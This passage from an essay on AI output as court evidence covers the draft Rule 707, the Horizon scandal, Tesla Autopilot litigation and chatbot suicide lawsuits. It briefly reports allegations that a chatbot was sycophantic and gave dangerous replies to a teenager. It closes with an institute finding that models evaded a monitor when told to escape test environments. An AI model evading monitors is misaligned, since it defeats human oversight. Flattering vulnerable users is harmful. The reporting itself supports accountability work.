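Courts still disagree about how much weight to give earlier rulings. Lemieux treated the many decisions admitting STRmix as evidence that scientists accepted it, although he also heard twelve days of testimony and argument. In 2026 New Jersey's supreme court ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, even though courts had accepted it for about a century, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*.

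## Rules for AI output offered as evidence

In the disputes over DNA software, the prosecution usually presented the result through a trained analyst. The defence could cross-examine the analyst and challenge the method under the Frye test or Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence. But many AI systems need no trained operator. A police officer can upload a photograph to a facial recognition program, or describe a crime to ChatGPT, and offer to tell the jury the answer.

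### Evidence from someone who pressed the button

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap in the federal evidence rules. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to those rules. If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the system is reliable. But the rule does not clearly apply to a lay witness (one who is not testifying as an expert) who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Nor does it clearly apply when a party files the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which lets the party show that a computer record is genuine without calling a live witness.

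Judges have already excluded AI-based opinions when an expert could not explain the tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed two examples in the papers for its May meeting. One was *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware. A damages expert used a program that scored each patent's importance, but could not explain how it calculated the scores. He understood a second program better, but gave its inputs equal weight without saying why. One input was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the judge doubted was a good sign of its value. The judge found his use of both programs unreliable.

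In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had used. The court put the same question to Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. It also asked whether Copilot's calculations were reliable enough for court, and received the answer that experts should verify them. Repeating the question was useful because it tested whether anyone could reproduce the result. Copilot's answer about its own reliability is weak evidence, since it is more output of the same kind.

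A party with an expert like these might do better without one, because Rule 702 might not apply at all if an assistant just printed out the program's answer. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, argues that a party should have to prove an AI system reliable whether or not an expert uses it. Hardly anyone disputes that principle, but lawyers disagree about whether courts need a new rule to apply it.

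### The rule published in August 2025

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 instead of changing Rule 702, because it had amended Rule 702 in 2023 and thought a passage about machines would be out of place in a general rule. It voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

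The published rule covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, including reliable methods reliably applied. The committee gave the example of a malpractice suit in which an AI report concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

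Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that judges might apply the stricter test to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The objection is stronger for location data than for footage, because a program may have to calculate where a phone was, while a video does not normally offer a conclusion that would require an expert.

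The rule also did not say that a party needed an expert to prove reliability. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argued that the text would therefore probably encourage unreliable evidence. Its lawyer Zac Morgan called the rule "not ready for primetime" in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). The committee had tried to prevent such evidence with an explanatory note saying that it did not want parties to replace live experts with machines, but a lawyer could still cite the rule as permission to try.

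### The redraft of May 2026

Capra prepared three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before trial. Another also required an expert at the trial, where the other side could cross-examine. The committee preferred the third, which normally requires an expert before trial but allows exceptions. It differs from the published rule as follows:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
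| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" conclusions offered without an expert | Conclusions produced by artificial intelligence and offered without an expert |
| Test | Refers to the requirements of Rule 702 | Writes out the same requirements |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a requirement | Ordinarily necessary to establish reliability; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Reasonable notice, giving a fair opportunity to respond |
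| Exceptions | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps |
| Definition of AI | None | Taken from a federal statute of 2020 |

The redraft says that a party must ordinarily "provide an expert". Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, took this to mean that the expert need not always testify in person, since experts can already submit written statements for *Daubert* hearings. The jury may therefore hear only from the person who ran the software, even when an expert has persuaded the judge.

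The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes a thermostat that decides when to turn on the heating, but the rule would cover much less because it applies only to conclusions that would otherwise require an expert. The Justice Department, which uses a different definition, was still worried about familiar forensic tools that combine AI with other software.

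The redraft would probably change little in cases like *Ortiz* and *Gissantaner*, where the prosecution presented the DNA results through experts and Rule 702 therefore already applied.

### What the judge would examine

In the draft note to the new version, the committee expects judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
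- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through research licences;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose.

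Most of these points came up in the DNA disputes. In *Ortiz*, for example, the main issue was whether the testing covered similar samples, and in *Pickett* it was access to the program's code.

A made-up example shows why similar circumstances matter. Suppose that a facial recognition program names the wrong person in 0.5% of searches with clear photographs and 5.5% of searches with blurred ones. If nine-tenths of the test photographs are clear, the overall error rate is

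0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

If the photograph in the case is blurred, the risk of error is five and a half times as high as this average.

The list would help a judge who did not know what to ask, and would give the defence a reason to demand answers before trial. But it appears only in the note, and the committee did not say how much each point should count. A court could still leave the jury to weigh gaps in an AI system's testing, as the appeals court did in *Gissantaner*, even if the note lists those gaps among the things a judge should look for.

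### Systems that nobody can explain

The committee also considered AI whose results nobody can explain. It attributed the difficulty to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is a little misleading. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, and the training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network gives good answers. The engineers can look at every number but usually cannot say why the numbers produce a particular answer.

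Under the draft note, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the process to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Modern facial recognition and chatbots both rely on neural networks, so this exception could decide most difficult cases.

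A stricter rule would exclude unexplained output. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney propose that an explanation must reasonably represent what the system did, be understandable to the listener, and be detailed enough to justify the result. They write that no expert can explain exactly how a generative AI system, which produces text or images, reached its findings. Courts that insist on a full explanation would therefore exclude such evidence, but courts that accept good testing instead might admit it. In another article in the committee's papers, Rewald and Simon suggest an "explainable-enough" standard, under which investigators would record which tools they had used and make their method as reproducible as the technology allows.

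Excluding every opaque system would encourage developers to make their systems easier to explain, and would protect defendants from errors that testing missed. But it would also keep out accurate evidence, including evidence that might clear someone. An explanation can also be wrong or unsupported, like the one Lifecodes gave for the extra bands in *Castro*. The committee seems right to accept testing, provided that judges insist on tests that resemble the case before them.

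### A facial recognition match in court

In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they did not know, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A police analyst ran the pictures through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including Willie Lynch. The analyst sent the officers Lynch's photograph, and they said he was the seller.

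The program rated each match with stars, and Lynch's photograph had one star. Before the trial, the analyst said she did not know the maximum number of stars or how the program worked. Lynch wanted to see the other photographs the program had returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court upheld his conviction, partly because he could not show that the people in those photographs resembled him, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. The court also noted that the jury had compared the officer's picture with Lynch himself.

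Suppose that a case with these facts came before a federal court, and the prosecution wanted an officer to tell the jury that the software had picked out Lynch. Under present law, the defence could make several objections:

- Rule 702 requires proof of reliability. The prosecution would reply that the officer is not an expert and is only reporting what appeared on the screen.
- Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. The prosecution could give the same reply, although a judge might reject it.
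- The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating what someone said out of court to prove that it is true. But the rule covers statements by people, and software is not a person.
- Rule 901 requires evidence that the program produces an accurate result. However, the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept this.
- Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

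A careful judge could exclude the match under Rule 403, or treat it as expert evidence and require proof that the program was reliable. A less careful judge could let the officer testify and leave the defence to point out the single star in cross-examination, though the officer might not be able to answer any questions about it.

Under the redraft, the prosecution would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert. On the facts above, the judge would not know:

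- what one star meant, or how often a match with one star was correct;
- how many photographs the program had searched, and how highly it had rated the other candidates;
- how often it named the wrong person when searching with a phone picture like this one;
- whether its error rate was different for people of Lynch's age and race;
- whether the analyst had edited the picture first, and whether another analyst would have chosen the same candidate;
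- whether the police had kept the version of the program they used, so that the defence could repeat the search.

A larger database of photographs creates more chances for a false match, just as a larger database of DNA profiles does.

Without this information, a judge applying the redraft should exclude the match. The exception for other proof would not help the prosecution, because it would have no validation studies for pictures of this kind. If an expert supplied good studies and the defence received the full list of candidates, the match might be admissible.

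The redraft might not have helped Lynch, however, because it applies only to AI output that a party offers at trial, and the officers could still have identified him from memory. They identified him after seeing the photograph that the software had helped to select, which may have influenced them. A defendant challenging that identification would need the other photographs just as much, but Rule 707 would not entitle him to them if the prosecution never mentioned the software to the jury.

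### What lawyers said about the proposal

The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without changes, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. These counts are a poor measure of opinion among lawyers in general, since people chose whether to write, but the comments led to most of the changes in the redraft.

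Several commenters thought the committee was trying to solve a problem that did not yet exist. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, said in May that parties were not yet offering AI evidence in court without experts. She also said that judges could already require experts under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

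Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said that defenders were seeing such evidence too. She said that police may not need an expert when they use Cellebrite, a brand of software for examining phones, simply to copy a phone's contents. But if they feed the contents into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, she said, the tool is doing an expert's work. Roth added that a judge could now let a lay witness present the tool's conclusions, such as which of the phone owner's contacts were most important, without applying Rule 702.

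The small number of court rulings is weak evidence that there is no problem. A court may never rule on the evidence if the defence does not object or the defendant pleads guilty, as in the first DNA cases. Still, Shapiro had a point, because the drafters had trouble deciding which technologies to cover, and more real examples would have helped.

Commenters also objected to the cost of experts. According to Proskauer, some feared an uneven contest between rich and poor litigants, and others thought parties might use the rule to cause delay. A defendant who wanted to offer AI evidence would face the same requirement as the prosecution. But without the rule, a defendant may have to pay an expert to show that the prosecution's system is unreliable, and defendants in the DNA disputes often could not do this. Requiring the party offering AI evidence to prove that it is reliable would probably help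 more defendants than it hurt.

Lawyers for Civil Justice represents companies and defence law firms. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it questioned whether a party could properly test AI evidence at trial, once a judge had admitted it, with no expert to cross-examine. The committee recognised this difficulty and suggested in its note that the opposing party might present its own expert or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. The judge could also warn jurors that machines make mistakes.

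A warning is unlikely to be enough, because jurors would still not know how often the machine in their case makes mistakes. Showing them inconsistent answers from that machine could be more effective. A defence lawyer did something similar with STRmix in *Caneiro*, but he had trained on the program and had a copy to run. The version of the rule that required an expert at trial would have been safer, but it would have made some reliable evidence more expensive to use.

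Some witnesses also wanted standards written specifically for machines. One argued in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) that readers should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". Capra replied that courts would then judge the same AI system by one standard when an expert used it and by another when no expert did. His objection is persuasive, and the list in the draft note already translates much of that vocabulary.

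Roth also suggested letting judges excuse late notice for good cause. The redraft makes notice a condition of admission, but a defendant may not know before trial that he will need AI evidence to answer the prosecution.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposed a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin thinks existing rules work well enough when an expert uses AI, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI.

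The committee had considered the hearsay rule and thought it a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But the hearsay rule applies to the statements of dead witnesses, who can't be cross-examined either, so this objection is not decisive. If nobody can question the source of a statement, that is a reason to exclude it unless something else makes it trustworthy.

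Bellin's approach has the advantage of excluding AI output by default. In the Lynch example, the judge wouldn't need to learn how facial recognition works before stopping the officer from repeating the program's answer. The prosecution would then have to call an expert or find an exception to the hearsay rule.

The exceptions are harder to apply. Courts admit some statements, such as those blurted out in shock, because the speaker is unlikely to be lying, and this reasoning makes no sense for software. Rule 807 has a broader exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To decide whether a facial recognition match had such guarantees, a judge would have to ask about error rates and testing, much as under Rule 707. The proposal would also need to define AI, or the reading on any clock or thermometer might count as hearsay.

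Bellin's proposal is easiest to apply to a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime, which should almost never reach a jury. For a specialised program with a record of testing, the proposal raises the same reliability questions that the committee was trying to answer.

### Where the rule stands

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Its members unanimously agreed to study the preferred redraft further and hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn. The redraft differs so much from the published rule that it would need another round of public comment.

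The committee planned to consider deepfakes at the same time. Rule 707 covers output that a party admits came from AI, while a separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers recordings and documents that an opponent says are AI fakes. The need for Rule 901(c) is also uncertain. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for October 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists the committee's meeting in Boston on October 15. One question for the symposium was whether the rules were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 would be years away, since in May any version was more than three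 years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

Until then, federal judges must rely on the existing rules. They can also consult a chapter on AI in the 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the handbook that contains Kaye's guide to DNA. The chapter may help a judge question an expert about an AI system, but it cannot require the prosecution to call an expert.

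## Lawsuits in which the behaviour of a computer system is itself in dispute

The evidence rules govern whether a party may use a computer's output to prove something else, such as who sold drugs in Jacksonville. In other cases the court has to judge the system's own behaviour, because someone claims the system was defective and did harm. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a car's data log can be excellent evidence that its driving software failed to stop the car at a stop sign.

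### What a claimant has to prove

The lawyers who sue AI companies mostly rely on ordinary product liability law, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. The details vary between American states, but the claimant usually has to prove some of these things, each to the standard of "more likely than not":

- Defect: the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was possible.
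- Failure to warn: the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.
- Negligence: the maker was careless, for example in how it tested the product.
- Causation: the defect, missing warning or carelessness led to the injury. Every claim needs this.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because another person's decision usually comes between the software and the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

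The outcome of these cases tends to depend on four kinds of record. Logs show what the system did. The exact version of the software lets an expert reproduce what happened. Test results show how often the company had seen the same fault, and internal messages show who knew about it and what they decided. A user may have a copy of the log, but the company normally holds the rest.

The version matters especially for a chatbot, because it can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose an expert feeds a logged conversation to the original model 1,000 times and gets a dangerous reply 20 times. The rate at that point in the conversation is 2%, which the expert can compare with the rate for a safer design. Testing a newer model would not show how often the original gives a dangerous reply.

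### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of these branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash they should have. If the cash fell short, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it sometimes prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales it could bring these prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim was also the investigator and the prosecutor.

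Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed did not exist. In 2015 a clerk serving the Scottish village of Dalmellington recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close as it should have, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short.

English law made such errors hard to expose. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section, partly because the requirement was hard to meet for complex systems. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

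Presuming that a computer works properly avoids a lot of unnecessary testimony about speed cameras and cash machines. But subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault before a court would doubt Horizon, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. When they asked for the files, the prosecution could reply that the subpostmasters had not identified a fault.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to trial in October 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Fujitsu's data. Without it, her expert, Charles McLachlan, could do little more than suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had put the accounts of about 40 branches out of balance. They warned in a note that the news might affect court cases where branches were disputing Horizon's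 figures. Misra's lawyers never saw the note. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would stop other defendants joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Many defendants never went to trial. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw her shortfall double while she was on the telephone to the Horizon helpline. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

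### The 2019 judgment

Former subpostmaster Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office in the High Court. The judge, Peter Fraser, held a separate trial about the Post Office's computer system, Horizon. The parties had agreed that he should decide how it worked and how reliable it was, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. During the trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down from the case, as he records in the judgment of the High Court (2019).

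The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, examined Fujitsu's own error records, including a "known error log" that the Post Office had at first been unwilling to disclose. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, relied more on statistics and estimated from overall figures that bugs could explain only a very small part of the claimants' losses.

Fraser preferred Coyne's approach. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists 29 suspected faults and the years in which branches experienced them. The first is the bug that Misra's lawyers had not heard about. Fraser concluded that the version of Horizon in use until about 2010 was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was somewhat better but still had many faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the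 subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon had been reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), Green, Donnelly and colleagues concluded that parties need a realistic case with careful evidence behind it. They had represented the claimants, but the judgment supports them on this.

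A made-up example shows why overall reliability was the wrong measure. Suppose that 10,000 branches close their accounts once a month, and that the system wrongly shows a large shortfall in 1 of every 10,000 accounts. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 24, then a third of the large shortfalls are false, even though the system gets 99.99% of accounts right. The Post Office investigated shortfalls, where the errors were, rather than accounts chosen at random.

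In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure made these prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own.

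The Court of Appeal blamed failures of investigation and disclosure, and I think it was right. Contrary evidence can rebut the presumption, and the Post Office had such evidence. Even if Parliament had kept section 69, a Fujitsu engineer could have testified that Horizon was working, as Jenkins in effect did. A new rule would also not help someone who pleads guilty before seeing the records. But the presumption gave prosecutors little reason to look for errors, and it gave judges a reason not to require a search.

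A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall has proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first have to disclose the system's known errors, security problems and audit reports. This would address the circularity, because a defendant would receive the error log before having to point to an error. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested leaving routine material such as text messages and breath tests out of any change, so it faced much the same problem of definition as the American committee that drafted Rule 707.

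### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

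Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs agreed that he had been careless but argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and exaggerated what the system could do.

The car had sent important data about the crash to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from a copy of the car's computer that showed the upload had taken place. Tesla eventually found its copy of the crash data and denied hiding it on purpose. Without the car's computer, the jury might have had to rely on whatever data Tesla could find.

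In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla has to pay 33% of that, roughly $43 million, in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled, and summarizes the verdict as a finding that Autopilot's design and rollout helped to make drivers inattentive.

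Jurors answer questions on a form and do not give reasons. Nobody outside the jury room knows whether they objected most to the missing road limits, the weak monitoring of drivers or the advertising, so an engineer could not learn from the verdict how to fix the defect.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla filed a motion for a new trial, arguing in part that references to Elon Musk's statements had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom rejected it in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. They argued about the size of the award and its effect on innovation, so a ruling in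 their favour may add little to what is known about Autopilot.

### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful death suit against an AI company in the United States.

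The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway did not decide what the chatbot had done or whether it caused Setzer's death.

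In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, but they did not publish the terms. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active on February 18. Unless the settlement falls through, no court will decide whether the chatbot was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations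 about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards, contrary to its terms of use.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a system can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous answer in the next message. The court will have to decide whether a safer design was feasible and would have made a difference. The moderation scores matter more to that decision than the number of times ChatGPT recommended help, because if the software detected the danger, OpenAI had information it could have acted on.

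In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). He also paused the cases until a judge could take charge of all of them, and during the pause no party could ask the court to compel the other side to produce records. By late July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases that it expected to join the group, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

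State governments have begun to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight attorneys general filed on October 14, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims in parallel. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. These are still allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to some of them.

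### Getting the records, and losing them again

An American court can order a company to hand over records that no customer or researcher could get by asking. In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Unlike the log of one conversation, a sample of that size could show how often a model does something.

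A judge can punish a company that refuses to hand over records. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes another Florida case, in which a family asked a state court to end the case in its favour because, it said, Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars. Those tests concerned hardware, but a court can impose the same sanction on a company that withholds a safety test of its software.

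The public may still learn little, because protective orders often cover commercial records, as they did in the DNA cases, and most lawsuits end in a settlement. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* offered to settle for $60 million before the trial. If Tesla had agreed, there would have been no verdict and probably much less publicity about the missing data. Many similar cases against the company had already ended in dismissal or settlement. In 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash, and asked the court to keep the amount secret.

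The families are hard to blame for settling, since they get money now and avoid the risk that a verdict in their favour will be overturned on appeal. But the company is also paying for secrecy, and the people who would have benefited from the evidence have no say in the settlement.

The Horizon claimants settled too, on December 11, 2019, for £57.75 million. About £46 million went to their lawyers and the investors who funded the case. By then Fraser had finished hearing the evidence on Horizon, and he published his judgment five days later. If the Post Office had settled a year earlier, he would not have made findings about the system.

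### Why a verdict is not a validation

Unlike a validation study, which measures how often a system is wrong, a court decides whether one party should pay another for one event. The 33% assigned to Tesla in *Benavides* is its share of the blame for a single crash and does not measure how often Autopilot fails to stop.

Adding up verdicts does not help much, because civil plaintiffs only have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. If 100 people each have evidence making it 60% likely that a chatbot caused their injury, and juries apply the law correctly, all 100 win, although the chatbot did not cause about 40 of the injuries. If the evidence makes it only 40% likely, all 100 lose, although the chatbot caused about 40 of the injuries.

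The number of lawsuits is no better as a measure of harm, because most people who are harmed never sue, and some of those who do would have come to harm anyway. OpenAI was reporting over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California. Fifty suits among that many users would not show that harm is extremely rare.

A verdict also depends on what each side can put before the court. In 2007, twelve years before Fraser's judgment, the High Court heard a claim by the Post Office against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire with a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton had called the helpline dozens of times about his accounts. He could not afford a lawyer and had no access to Fujitsu's full error records, and the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. The costs of about £321,000 bankrupted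 him. The 2019 judgment also covered the early version of Horizon, but the claimants in that case had lawyers, an expert and the error log.

Juries have disagreed about Autopilot too. In 2023 two California juries found for Tesla after other crashes. All three verdicts may be correct, since the crashes were different, but a buyer can't tell from Tesla's two wins and one loss whether Autopilot is safe.

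### What lawsuits find that tests do not

Lawyers who bring these cases reasonably reply that companies choose what to test and what to publish. A voluntary test would hardly have revealed that Post Office staff were worrying about a bug's effect on court cases, or that Tesla had the crash data it said it could not find. Testing a model also doesn't show what its makers knew when they released it. The plaintiffs in the suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of these cases, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). If those warnings exist, the public will most likely see them through disclosure, unless a whistleblower publishes them first.

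The threat of paying damages can also make a company test more carefully before it releases a product. But it could discourage the company from writing down the dangers it finds, since a memo about a danger is evidence that the company knew about it. The FBI's scientists made a similar complaint about their proficiency tests.

I think the lawyers are right that litigation uncovers facts that nothing else would. But it does so reliably only when someone refuses to settle and the court gives reasons for its decision. The public learned a great deal about Horizon from Fraser's judgment because a judge, unlike a jury, had to give reasons for each finding. State attorneys general may be better placed than a grieving family to hold out for such a judgment, or at least to insist that a settlement keeps the test results and internal warnings public.

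## Independent testing of AI systems outside court

To do for AI what the two National Research Council panels did for DNA evidence, an outside body would have to test the systems, have enough access to find their faults, and publish results that a court could use. The several kinds of organisation that now test AI systems differ in who chooses the testers, what the testers may see, who controls publication, and how easily a court could use the findings.

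### Government institutes

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States followed with one inside NIST, the standards agency that also reviewed the studies of DNA mixture software. In 2025 the two governments renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A government chooses the testers at these institutes, but they have mostly depended on companies agreeing to give them access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the two institutes later published joint tests of a model from each company. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone on long tasks.

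These tests mainly concern dangers to the public. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that recent models, when told to escape weak test environments, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This finding is important for safety, but it would not help a judge decide whether a facial recognition match is reliable.

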